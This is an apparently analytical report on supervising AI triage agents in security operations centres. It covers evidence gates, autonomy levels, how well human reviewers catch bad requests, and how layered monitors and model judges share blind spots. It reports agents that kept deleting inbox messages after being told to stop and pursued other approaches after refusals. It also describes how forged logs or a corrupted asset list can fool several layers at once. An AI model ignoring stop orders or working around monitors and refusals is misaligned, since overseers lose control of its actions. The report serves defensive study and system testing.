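Suppose an attacker has taken over the email account of the supplier that prints a company's payslips. The attacker uses it to send the payroll clerk an invoice, with a link to the supplier's real file-sharing site and a new bank account number in the document. The mail server confirms the sender, every link leads to the supplier and nobody visits an unfamiliar site. The evidence meets all six requirements and every record is authentic, so the agent closes the alert and the company pays the attacker.

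The company could require someone to phone the supplier whenever an invoice contains new bank details. This would stop the fraud if the software recognised the change, but it would not stop an attacker who used the same email account for something else.

Ng and colleagues acknowledge that hard evidence can be wrong. In one study they cite, 7.8% of software patches that looked correct on a coding benchmark failed when researchers ran more of the developers' own tests. Their formal definition requires only that a program can accept or reject the evidence, so a program that accepts any completed search would qualify, even if the search had nothing to do with the alert. Whoever writes the gate still has to decide what evidence would support the conclusion.

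Banstola and colleagues describe a real case in which an authentic record supported a false finding. A Windows computer had contacted a harmless service that shows visitors their public internet address. Some malware uses such services, so the alert included a link to one malware sample as background. The assistant looked up the sample's hash and reported the malware as if it were on the computer, although its draft also stated that a search of the computer's own records had found no match. The hash and the lookup were genuine, so a gate that only required a cited tool result would have accepted the finding. A gate that required the hash to appear in the computer's own records would have rejected it.

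The analyst closed that alert as benign. Across 108 tickets, analysts reused at least some of the assistant's text in 91% but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. They also deleted its stated uncertainty from 26 tickets before filing them. They may have had good reasons, such as knowing about the students' tunnels. But unless they record those reasons, a later reader will see a firmer conclusion than the cited evidence supports.

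The redesigned system from Tsegai and colleagues is meant to check whether there is enough evidence, as well as whether there is any. Its agents can close an alert only if they have positive evidence that the activity was harmless or have investigated thoroughly enough to justify closing it. They made an average of 4.79 tool calls before closing an alert and 2.27 before escalating one, whereas the five original designs made about as many calls before closing as before escalating.

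The final judge in this system overturned 31 proposed verdicts, all correctly. In every case, the investigating agent had proposed escalating a harmless alert, so the judge never corrected a proposal to dismiss a real attack. On a subset of 300 alerts, the investigator alone caught 92.6% of the attacks, the same share as the full system. The reduction in missed attacks therefore seems to come mainly from how the investigator gathers evidence, and the later review mostly removes false alarms.

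In a second set of alerts, the investigator, the challenger and the judge all missed one attack. The attacker was trying many web addresses on a server, and the alert concerned one of them. The investigator searched for that exact address, which appeared only once, so the search returned only the original alert. The phishing gate's rule about searches would have accepted this result, because the search finished and returned the known record. Searching for everything the same visitor had requested would probably have revealed the attack, but the gate's author would have had to think of requiring that search.

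## Which actions need a person's approval

An evidence gate can establish that the agent ran its searches, but someone still has to decide whether the agent may act on the results without asking. That decision sets the agent's autonomy, which is how independently it may act. Its authority is the range of actions it may take at all. Under the night-shift lead's policy, the triage agent had no authority to isolate servers. It had authority to isolate both staff laptops and payroll machines, but it had less autonomy with payroll machines because it needed the lead's approval first.

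How much autonomy the agent gets should depend on three properties of the action. Reversibility is whether someone can undo the action, and how quickly and easily. Reach is how many people and systems a mistake would affect, which security staff often call the blast radius. Delay is the harm that occurs while the action waits for a person's approval. Isolating a laptop inconveniences one employee and is easy to undo, while an intruder left on it can copy files within minutes, so there is a good case for letting the agent act alone. Permanently deleting a mailbox is hard to undo and seldom urgent, so a person should approve it. Main servers are the difficult case, because isolating one needlessly or too slowly can be very expensive.

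Undoing a mistake also requires someone to notice it. If an agent wrongly isolates a laptop from the network, the laptop's owner will call the help desk, but nobody will call about an alert the agent wrongly closed.

### The Security Autonomy Matrix

In August 2026, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser published the Security Autonomy Matrix, a table in which a company records these decisions. It has one row for each workflow where an agent's mistakes could be costly or hard to reverse. In his summary for SANS, Zeltser sorts an agent's actions into five classes:

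- Read: a wrong read changes nothing but may expose data.
- Write: a wrong change may be recoverable, at a cost.
- Send: nobody can unsend a message.
- Spend: an agent can use up a budget before anyone notices.
- Delete: the loss may be permanent.

Each class gets its own level of autonomy, from L0 to L4.

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| L0, Manual | A person does all the work |
| L1, Advisory | The agent recommends and a person acts |
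| L2, Supervised | The agent acts after a person approves each action |
| L3, Conditional | The agent acts within set limits and a person handles exceptions |
| L4, Independent | The agent acts and a person audits afterwards |

Zeltser considers the move from L2 to L3 the biggest jump in authority, because L3 is the first level at which the agent can act without approval of each action. He would require approval for anything a company can't undo before the damage spreads. A company can often redesign an action so that it can undo the action in time. If the agent quarantines suspicious emails instead of deleting them, an administrator can restore a legitimate one, so the agent can handle routine removals alone.

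A row for the triage agent might look like this:

| Decision | Entry for triage of computer alerts |
|---|---|
| Autonomy: read | L4 for searching logs |
| Autonomy: write | L3 for closing alerts that pass the evidence gate and for isolating up to five staff laptops an hour; L2 for payroll machines and for disabling accounts |
| Autonomy: send | L2 for emails to employees |
| Autonomy: spend | L3 within a fixed daily budget for model use |
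| Autonomy: delete | No authority |
| Accountable person | Ingrid Moller, SOC manager |
| Where a person steps in | The night-shift lead approves L2 actions and can release any machine; the deputy covers breaks |
| Remaining risk | The agent closes an alert about a real attack, or an intruder spreads while a request waits |
| What reopens the decision | A new model version, one attack found among closed alerts, or too many needless isolations |
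| Expiry | 31 January 2027 |

The write class needs several entries because the agent uses the same command to isolate a laptop and a payroll machine, but the two actions differ greatly in how much they affect. The reference monitor can then enforce these limits, as it did for the payroll laptop.

The expiry date is useful because an agent's autonomy is based on its record with a particular model, which the company may replace within months. Once the date passes, anything above L2 falls back to L2 until Moller renews it. This is less strict than the night-shift lead's grant, which ended outright at six in the morning.

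Many SOCs have written down far less than this. In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), 41% of organisations use generative AI for security tasks under strict policy, 39% use it informally with no policy, and 13% want to use it but don't yet. The survey question covers both an analyst who asks a chatbot to explain a log and an agent that isolates computers, so these figures don't show how many agents act without written limits.

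The row still has no limit on needless isolations. In Zeltser's phishing example, removing two legitimate emails in a quarter is enough to reduce the agent's autonomy. An agent that isolates laptops could easily isolate two needlessly in its first hour and still be worth having.

### When acting alone pays

Suppose the SOC receives 10,000 alerts, of which 20 are real attacks. The agent has 95% sensitivity, meaning it flags 95% of the real attacks, and 98% specificity, meaning it correctly leaves 98% of the harmless alerts alone. It therefore flags

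- 20 × 0.95 = 19 real attacks, and
- 9,980 × 0.02 ≈ 200 harmless alerts.

Only 19 of its 219 flags are correct, about 9%. Both error rates are low, but there are 499 harmless alerts for every real one, so mistakenly flagging even a small share of the harmless ones produces far more false flags than there are attacks.

Whether the agent should isolate each flagged machine immediately depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that acting immediately, instead of waiting for a person, prevents 20 units of harm on each real attack, or 380 units over all 19. If a needless isolation of a laptop does 1 unit of harm, the 200 mistakes do 200 units, and acting immediately reduces total harm by 180 units. If every machine were a main server and a needless isolation did 50 units of harm, the mistakes would do 10,000 units, and acting immediately would increase total harm by 9,620 units.

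In general, if the agent isolates J machines justifiably and N needlessly, acting at once pays when

J × B > N × C,

where B is the harm avoided on a real attack and C is the cost of a needless isolation. With J = 19, N = 200 and B = 20, this holds only while C is below 1.9. The case for laptops is therefore less secure than it looks. At 3,000 alerts a day, the agent would cut off about 60 employees a day for nothing, and a company that finds this intolerable probably values a needless isolation at more than 1.9 units.

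The server result also depends on B, the amount saved per attack by acting at once. Ransomware on a main server may do much more harm than malware on a laptop, and if B were above about 526 units, automatic isolation would be worthwhile there too. With B at 20, it would be worthwhile only if the agent needlessly isolated servers at most seven times in 10,000 alerts, which requires a specificity above 99.9%.

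The same agent's flags are right much more often where attacks are common. In a sample of emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious, almost 12% were malicious. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 86% of the agent's flags would be right. A company therefore shouldn't give an agent the same autonomy for computer alerts as for phishing just because the model is the same.

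The share of harmless alerts that an agent wrongly flags is easy to confuse with the share of its actions that are wrong. In this example, the first is 2% and the second is 91%. Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the software company Dariel, told IT-Online that leaders might accept that one or two percent of an agent's immediate actions will be wrong and need reversing by hand. Two percent would allow roughly one needless isolation for every 49 justified ones.

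Few organisations collect the data the calculation requires. Bromiley reports that only 25% track how many real threats their AI catches, and 17% formally track its false-positive rate. Time and cost savings are the most common measure, at 45%, but an agent can save time while missing attacks.

### What reviewers let through

Having an agent ask a person before it acts helps only if the person rejects bad requests. Most of the direct evidence on whether people do so comes from outside security operations, and it is not encouraging.

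Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove that people approve carelessly. To test this, the company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

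Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with that classifier. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a SOC would. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

Better information does seem to help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asked to send the auditor a file, without mentioning that it had built the file from the full invoice data.

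| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact inputs to the tool | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Organising the facts may have helped further, but after adjustment the data are compatible with no difference.

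If the night-shift lead did as well as the volunteers who used the best screen, she would approve about 48 of the 200 needless isolations and reject about three of the 19 justified ones. These figures are only a rough guide because the volunteers were judging emails, documents and purchases, but they are a reason not to treat her approval as a guarantee that an isolation is justified, especially for a server.

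People also tend to put off decisions that they could settle in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated assistant. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who decided on every action approved those seven 40% of the time. Some of these approvals were reasonable, since one of the seven was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight.

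Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Given the options "allow", "ask" and "never", they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the assistant asked them about an action that went beyond their request, they approved it 67% of the time. The share of these excessive actions that they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than in the group that decided on everything. Yan recruited some of this group's members later without random assignment, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, a SOC manager who enters L2 for every action in the matrix is also choosing "ask", which leaves nearly every decision to whoever is on shift.

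### Analysts who see the agent's verdict

Security analysts might be more careful than volunteers. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a Microsoft trial in which 167 analysts each sorted 25 reported emails. One group worked without the agent, another saw the agent's verdict and reasons, and a third saw the emails in the agent's order without knowing that an AI had chosen it.

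The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email that the agent had supposedly classified as harmless and one harmless email that it had supposedly classified as malicious. Analysts who saw a false "harmless" verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those who saw no verdict. Going along with a machine's answer in this way is called automation bias. The analysts had some reason to trust the agent, because Bono had told them that 95% of its "harmless" verdicts were correct.

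For false "malicious" verdicts, 54% of analysts with the agent made the same mistake, compared with 48% without it. Bono concludes that they weren't rubber-stamping these verdicts. The difference is not statistically significant, but with one such email per analyst the trial could have missed a moderate effect. Analysts with the agent also spent 53% more time on malicious emails, about 2.8 minutes each instead of 1.9. (The paper gives these times in seconds, but nobody checks an email's links and attachments in two seconds.)

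Bono argues that the trial supports letting the agent close emails it considers harmless, as Microsoft's product does, because analysts mostly agree with those verdicts. Having analysts confirm each verdict does seem to add little, but a SOC could instead have them review a random sample of closed emails with the verdict hidden. Analysts who weren't shown a verdict caught 83% of the planted attacks, so this blind check should reveal far more of the agent's mistakes than asking analysts to confirm its verdicts.

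Analysts can still benefit from an agent overall. Working with the vendor Dropzone AI, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, randomly assigned 148 participants to investigate two alerts with or without the vendor's tool. Those with the tool were 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurate. However, these results don't show how often participants noticed when the tool was wrong.

SOC staff seem aware of the danger. The practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked overreliance on AI above invented output as a concern. The paper suggests testing senior and junior analysts under time pressure, with and without an AI's reasoning, sources and confidence. Such an experiment should also include requests to isolate machines, because judging whether an email is malicious is a different task from deciding whether to disconnect a server.

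### Too slow and too tired

People who want more automation object that approval restores the delay the agent was meant to remove. As Slankamenac told IT-Online, the response may still depend on one person's approval even when the agent has done all the investigating. The reading time is manageable, since at 3,000 alerts a day the agent in the example would make about 66 requests, which would take the lead a little over half an hour at 33 seconds each. But a request can wait much longer if the lead is dealing with another incident, and an attacker can use all of that time.

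This objection is weaker for the rest of triage. Banstola and colleagues built a university assistant that could only read data, and analysts decided every ticket. The researchers estimate that it still saved its most frequent users 30–50% of the time per ticket, although they compared measured times with the analysts' own estimates of manual work. Gathering evidence takes up most of the time in triage, so a company can keep much of the saving while a person makes the final decision.

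Having analysts review every alert can also reduce protection. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models analysts who recognise 90% of the real attacks they review. When they review all alerts instead of a small share, the probability of acting on a false alarm falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the probability of detecting an attack also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%. The size of that loss depends on the assumed 90%, but some loss is inevitable whenever a fallible person can veto correct alerts.

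The other objection is that tired reviewers approve almost anything, and the coding study supports it. Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, so a SOC shouldn't treat them as proof that the agent should have more autonomy.

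Approving actions without thinking about them is worse than automating them, because it adds delay without preventing mistakes. Both objections are therefore reasons to ask for approval less often and reserve it for actions with serious consequences. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes blocking dangerous actions outright first, then allowing low-risk ones, and sending only the rest to a person.

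A company can also have a person approve several actions at once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that have the user approve a plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. Some probably reject a plan because they want the work done differently, but they must at least have read it. The triage agent could ask the lead for permission, valid until four o'clock, to isolate up to 20 staff laptops that have downloaded a particular file. She would make one considered decision instead of up to 20 quick ones, and the monitor would enforce the limits.

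The company should also measure how often its reviewers catch bad requests. It can occasionally insert a request that ought to be refused, as Anthropic did, and make sure that approving it has no effect. If the lead approves most of these, the company should reduce the number of requests or stop allowing the agent to take the action.

A 2026 survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical SOC work. That seems right for main servers and important accounts. The case for waiting for a person's approval is much weaker for a staff laptop that the company can reconnect in a minute, provided the agent's record shows that it isn't disconnecting large numbers of them.

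### Undoing mistakes and stopping the agent

If an agent acts without approval, the company needs a reliable way to reverse what it does. For each action, the company should know which command reverses it, who may give that command and how long it takes, and it should test the reversal before relying on it. Some effects will remain even after a reversal. If an agent disables a backup program's account overnight, an administrator can re-enable it in seconds, but that doesn't create the backups the program missed.

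*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a simulated SOC in which analysts gradually gave an AI assistant more autonomy. They first checked its verdicts on phishing emails. As they came to trust it, they let it act under supervision and reversed unintended blocks. Aaron Bugal, Sophos's field security officer for Asia-Pacific and Japan, similarly told PCQuest that the first 90–180 days are especially important for reviewing an agent's completed investigations.

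The company can also set an action to reverse automatically. An isolation might end after four hours unless an analyst renews it, so a forgotten mistake wouldn't keep someone offline all weekend. But if nobody reviews the case, an intruder would also get the connection back. Automatic release therefore suits isolations based on weak evidence better than isolations for confirmed attacks.

An agent may not follow a typed order to stop, because that order is an instruction like any other. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent continued with another approach.

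To be dependable, a stop button has to work outside the model. When the lead presses it, the monitor should deny all new requests, cancel any that are waiting, and revoke the credentials of the agent and its sub-agents. It should give the lead a list of existing isolations to review but leave them in place, because releasing them all could reconnect an attacker. Anyone on shift should be able to stop the agent, but only Moller or her deputy should be able to restart it.

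Switching the agent off during an attack can help the intruder. Suppose an intruder sets off false alarms on 300 laptops and the agent starts isolating the laptops. If the lead stops the agent, most of the roughly 125 new alerts arriving each hour will go unread, which may be what the intruder wanted. A partial stop would be better. She could reduce isolation from L3 to L2 and let the agent keep searching logs and sorting alerts. A full stop makes sense if someone has stolen the agent's credentials or if its verdicts look manipulated.

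The SOC also needs a plan for working without the agent, since the provider may have an outage or block the investigation, as happened to Hugging Face. Older automation can isolate laptops in response to a few kinds of unmistakable alert, and analysts can start with alerts from the most important machines. Analysts will do this badly if they have never done it before. One respondent to Bromiley's survey warned that without practice, "when the AI fails, we'll lack the skills to address the security issues". The team could run an occasional shift with the agent switched off, preferably on a quiet day, and measure the backlog at the end.

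## Whether several layers protect better than one

The triage agent now has trained resistance to planted instructions, a monitor that checks its actions, an evidence gate for closing alerts and a night-shift lead who approves the riskier requests. Security engineers call this arrangement defence in depth, which *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes as independent controls that each cover the others' failures.

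Layers are independent only if each is no more likely to miss a bad action when the others have missed it. A layer also protects only against the harms it checks for, so the monitor doesn't protect against a wrongly closed alert.

### How a shared blind spot changes the arithmetic

Suppose three layers check every action and each misses 10% of the bad ones. If they are independent, the share that gets past all three is

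0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1%. Of 1,000 bad actions, one gets through.

Now suppose the layers share a blind spot that covers 5% of bad actions, all of which they miss. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so outside the blind spot it misses (0.10 − 0.05) / 0.95 ≈ 5.3%. Even if the layers are independent everywhere else, the share that gets through is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501.

About 50 of the 1,000 bad actions now get through instead of one, although each layer would still miss 10% if tested separately.

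A fourth layer with the same blind spot would stop almost none of those 50. A much worse layer that misses half of all bad actions would stop about 25, provided its misses are unrelated to the blind spot. The 5% applies only to ordinary cases, because an attacker who discovers the blind spot can aim every attempt at it.

### Why layers miss the same cases

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, considers what happens when related AI models write software and also check it. The probability that a flaw escapes is

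P_esc = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t).

Here, b is the probability that the builder introduces a flaw in a given situation, and t is the probability that the verifier misses it. E is the average over situations. Cov, the covariance, is positive when situations that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. In a SOC, the builder could be the triage agent and the verifier a second model that judges its actions. If each fails 10% of the time and they share the 5% blind spot, the first term is 1% and the covariance adds about 4.3 percentage points.

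The most obvious cause of shared mistakes is using the same base model for the agent and the judge that checks it. If the agent mistakes an attacker's encoded command for an installation script, a judge built on the same model will probably do the same. Buying the judge from another company may not help much, because AI companies train on overlapping public data. Ghanem adds that two organisations can be formally independent and still license the same model.

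Otherwise independent layers can also rely on the same wrong fact. Suppose the equipment list shows the payroll laptop as an ordinary staff laptop. The monitor would then let the agent isolate it without approval. A judge that consults the list wouldn't flag the action either, and if the request did reach the lead, she would see the same wrong label on her screen.

A forged log can also mislead several layers at once. An intruder who controls a server might write entries that make copied files look like a nightly backup. The agent treats the entries as accurate, the judge reads them and reaches the same conclusion, and the evidence gate confirms only that the record the agent cited exists.

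People share blind spots too. Ghanem cites Knight and Leveson's experiment, which compared 27 programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A reviewer who sees the agent's verdict first is not independent either, as the Microsoft phishing trial showed.

### Two judges, or a judge and a set of rules

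*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap for checks on agents' actions, using 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which the checks should have blocked. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns. The other four were language-model judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Missed by both if independent | Missed by both in the test |
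|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(P) / ln(g),

where P is the share that every layer misses and g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. Two independent layers score 2, and two equally accurate layers that always fail together score 1. The rules and the judge score about 2.1, while the two judges score about 1.3. Even all four judges together score only 1.65 if sending an action to a person counts as a miss. Changing vendor made little difference, since a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek paired with OpenAI's scored 1.26 by the same count.

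Making a single layer more accurate can also leave the combined protection unchanged. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through.

These results favour combining rules with a judge, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Nobody was trying to get past the checks, and all the actions came from the project that wrote the rules. The rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in the part of the test covering cloud services and other areas they were not written for. When Yang tried a collection of risky commands from another team, every layer missed most of them, and the misses of paired rules and judges were about midway between complete overlap and independence. Even on the main data, a formal test failed to establish independence, so Yang only showed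 that no overlap was detected there.

A SOC that already has one model judging actions should therefore probably work on rules for its own equipment before buying a second one. Those rules will help only if they cover the actions its agents take.

### When separate checks can work together

Ng and colleagues offer a more formal argument for combining layers. Suppose a system has monitors h₁ to hₙ, each of which enforces a safety property φᵢ, and evidence gates H₁ to Hₘ for tasks T₁ to Tₘ. Their compositional gating proposition has two conditions:

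- No two monitors observe the same type of event.
- The programs that verify the evidence for different tasks are independent of each other.

If both conditions hold, the combined system enforces every property, φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ, and accepts the work only when it has hard evidence for every task.

A monitor that limits log searches and another that limits outgoing emails would meet the first condition. The monitors for isolating computers would not, because the check on the lead's grant, the hourly limit and the rule that keeps one on-call laptop connected all examine the same requests. Rules about the same events can also conflict. For example, one rule might reconnect every isolated laptop after four hours, while another forbids reconnecting a machine whose case is still open.

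When monitors share events, Ng and colleagues suggest proving that each one works under stated assumptions about the others. The work of proving this can grow exponentially with the size of the system, but they expect it to be manageable for the small monitors companies typically use. A SOC could avoid much of this work by putting all its isolation rules in one policy and stating which rule takes precedence when they conflict.

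The second condition is also hard to meet. The phishing gate checked the sender's domain and the links in the email against the same list of suppliers, so anyone who can add a false entry to that list can defeat both checks. Separate gates for separate tasks may well depend on the same list or log store.

The proposition assumes that each monitor enforces its own property perfectly, and shows that in a system that meets both conditions, the monitors still do so when combined. It does not show that miss rates multiply, as they would if the layers failed independently, and it does not cover harms for which nobody wrote a property.

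### Fifty-two incidents, judged afterwards

Ng and colleagues' practical evidence for layers is a review of 52 public incidents from March 2016 to January 2026. They judged that controls outside the model could have fully prevented 40 of them and partly prevented another 11. These controls were input filtering, tool permissions, output filters, sandboxes and monitoring of the agent's trace. The remaining incident involved Meta's CICERO, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy.

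These totals group all the layers together, so they don't show which layer would have helped most often or how many incidents needed more than one. If a single well-placed permission check would have been enough in most cases, the survey is good evidence for having that check but little evidence for having five layers.

Hindsight probably makes the 40 too high. Someone who already knows that an agent deleted a database can easily imagine a rule against deleting databases, but the company had to think of the rule beforehand and set it up correctly. Ng and colleagues describe a disputed case at Amazon Web Services. According to reports, engineers let the coding agent Kiro try to delete and recreate an environment before a 13-hour disruption. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, which would mean that the protective layer existed but failed.

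A fairer test would have one group write policies for the systems involved without knowing about the incidents, and another group count how many of the incidents those policies would have stopped. The survey also leaves out attacks that existing layers or well-trained models stopped, because companies rarely report those.

### Should a company remove the model's own defences?

In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao argue for removing the model's trained defences because, with a monitor in place, the model doesn't need to lose ability by learning to resist attacks. As a demonstration, they describe planted instructions, such as one to delete a user's account. An undefended model refuses that instruction, while a defended one carries out 78% of such attacks. That figure probably overstates the harm of the training because of how the underlying study selected its attacks.

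David and Gervais conclude that production systems "still need alignment" along with sandboxes, policy checks and verified evidence. In their security tasks, the less-restricted version of Gemma 26B took at least one unsafe action, such as trying to leave the sandbox or reach outside systems, in 5.3% of runs. The less-restricted Llama did so in 3.3%, and the less-restricted versions of the other two models took no unsafe actions.

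The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they studied different kinds of training. Li and Zhao's evidence about lost ability comes from small open models trained to resist planted instructions. They exclude content moderation from their criticism, so they could still want a model to refuse to write ransomware. David and Gervais studied general alignment training and did not test planted instructions. Their paired models may also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't show how many unsafe actions alignment training prevents. Their conclusion is a sensible recommendation, but the experiment doesn't prove it.

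Running the same agent behind the same monitor, with and without the trained defences, would settle the matter. Suppose attackers plant 1,000 instructions a year, of which an undefended model follows 200 and a defended one 50. If the monitor independently misses 10% of the resulting actions, 20 harmful actions get through without the training and five with it. The training is then worth having if it has few drawbacks, but not if it makes the agent abandon a third of its ordinary alerts, as some of the small models might.

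Both numbers could fall to zero for an action that a rule covers exactly, such as isolating a server, and Li and Zhao's argument is strongest there. It is weak for verdicts, which the monitor does not check. A company should therefore keep trained resistance that barely reduces the work a model can do, as with Meta's version of SecAlign, and test whether training that reduces it more is worth the loss. Most SOCs rent their models and can't remove the training, so they make this decision when they choose a model.

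### What official guidance asks for

Government agencies mostly recommend controls outside the model. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, covers risks including those from excessive privileges, poor configuration and the agent's own behaviour. In its notice of the publication, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) tells organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. It also calls for strict privilege controls, strong identity management, continuous monitoring and human oversight.

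Strict privileges work the same way whatever the model outputs. Human oversight depends on reviewers noticing bad requests, and many don't. Gradual introduction relies partly on the model, because a company that gives an agent more freedom after a good record assumes the agent will keep behaving in much the same way. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies also want human approval for high-impact actions and better tests designed for agents. They list misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour among the risks, so they don't treat the model's training as irrelevant.

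The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on agents in cyber defence (July 2026) is closer to a SOC's situation. It recommends regular attack exercises and "multiple, overlapping layers" that secure inputs, data sources, tools, model outputs and messages between agents. A company could meet the recommendation for layers with two similar judges, which in Yang's test were little better than one. Extra layers also add risk. According to the joint guidance, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, "every individual component in an agentic AI system widens the attack surface", and a second judge that reads logs gives an attacker another model to manipulate.

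OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has written one for AI agents. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, it introduces the principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. OWASP also recommends least privilege, strict input validation and human oversight. These layers are not independent if the failure of one leads to the failure of another. OWASP warns that failures can spread this way, for instance when an attacker changes an agent's goal, the agent misuses a tool, the damage spreads and people trust the result.

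NIST's 2025 guidance covers incident response in general. Its advice on automating containment supports giving agents a role and having a way to override them, but leaves each company to decide how far to trust a particular model.

### Testing the whole system

A company can't tell from separate tests of each layer how well the layers work together. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around small open models and attacked them with prompts tailored to each safeguard. Wherever the data allowed a comparison, estimates from the separate tests understated how many attacks got past the combined system. The estimated rate of false refusals for the combined system was also too low, at 60% compared with a measured 83%.

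The result also depended heavily on the attacker. One safeguard, a model that classifies prompts and answers, cut the success rate of one type of attack from 74% to 3%. Another type still succeeded 19% of the time, with a thirtieth of the computing budget. The main model in these tests dates from 2023 and the attacks sought harmful text, so the percentages don't apply to a SOC. A SOC should still let its testers learn how the defences work and try several methods.

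For the triage agent, a test could run in a copy of the company's systems as follows:

1. Collect past attacks, ordinary harmless alerts, planted instructions and requests outside the grant.
2. Run them with every layer on, and record which layer stops each bad action and how much ordinary work the agent completes.
3. Turn off one layer at a time to see what the others catch without it.
4. Corrupt something that several layers rely on, for example by listing a payroll laptop as a staff laptop or forging a server's logs.
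5. Make the monitor, the equipment list and the lead unavailable in turn.

Recording where each attack stops matters because the final outcome can hide a weak layer. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) describes a system in which the model complied with every attack but the agent software let none of them run. A test of outcomes alone would give that system a perfect score, even though it had only one working defence.

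The company also has to decide whether sending an action to a person counts as stopping it. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if escalations counted as stops, but 9.8% if they didn't. If reviewers approved 24% of the escalated actions, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with the best screen, the miss rate would be about 3.5%. Miss rates are also less certain when there are few test cases. All five of Yang's layers together missed two of 560 dangerous actions, which is consistent with a true miss rate of about 0.04% to 1.3%.

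A new model version requires a new test of the whole system, even if the provider calls it an improvement. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. But the older model also wrongly objected to 76 of 379 harmless actions, and the newer one to four. The two runs differed slightly in how the judges received the actions, but Yang attributes most of the difference in misses to the version. A SOC that switched between these judges would have to reconsider how many requests its lead can handle and how much it relies on its other layers.

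Changes outside the model can matter just as much. When David and Gervais made their agent software more tolerant of malformed tool requests, the less-restricted Gemma 31B succeeded in ten of 50 runs, up from five. A company should also repeat the full test after it adds a tool, widens a permission or rewrites the agent's prompt. After a small policy change, it can rerun only the cases that the change could affect.

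Some model changes come without notice. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 through a coding assistant, but an older version, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was a field recording which model had replied. The triage agent's software should log that field on every call and compare it with the version the company tested. If the two differ, the monitor can require the lead's approval for every isolation and leave closures to analysts until somebody has tested the version that replied.
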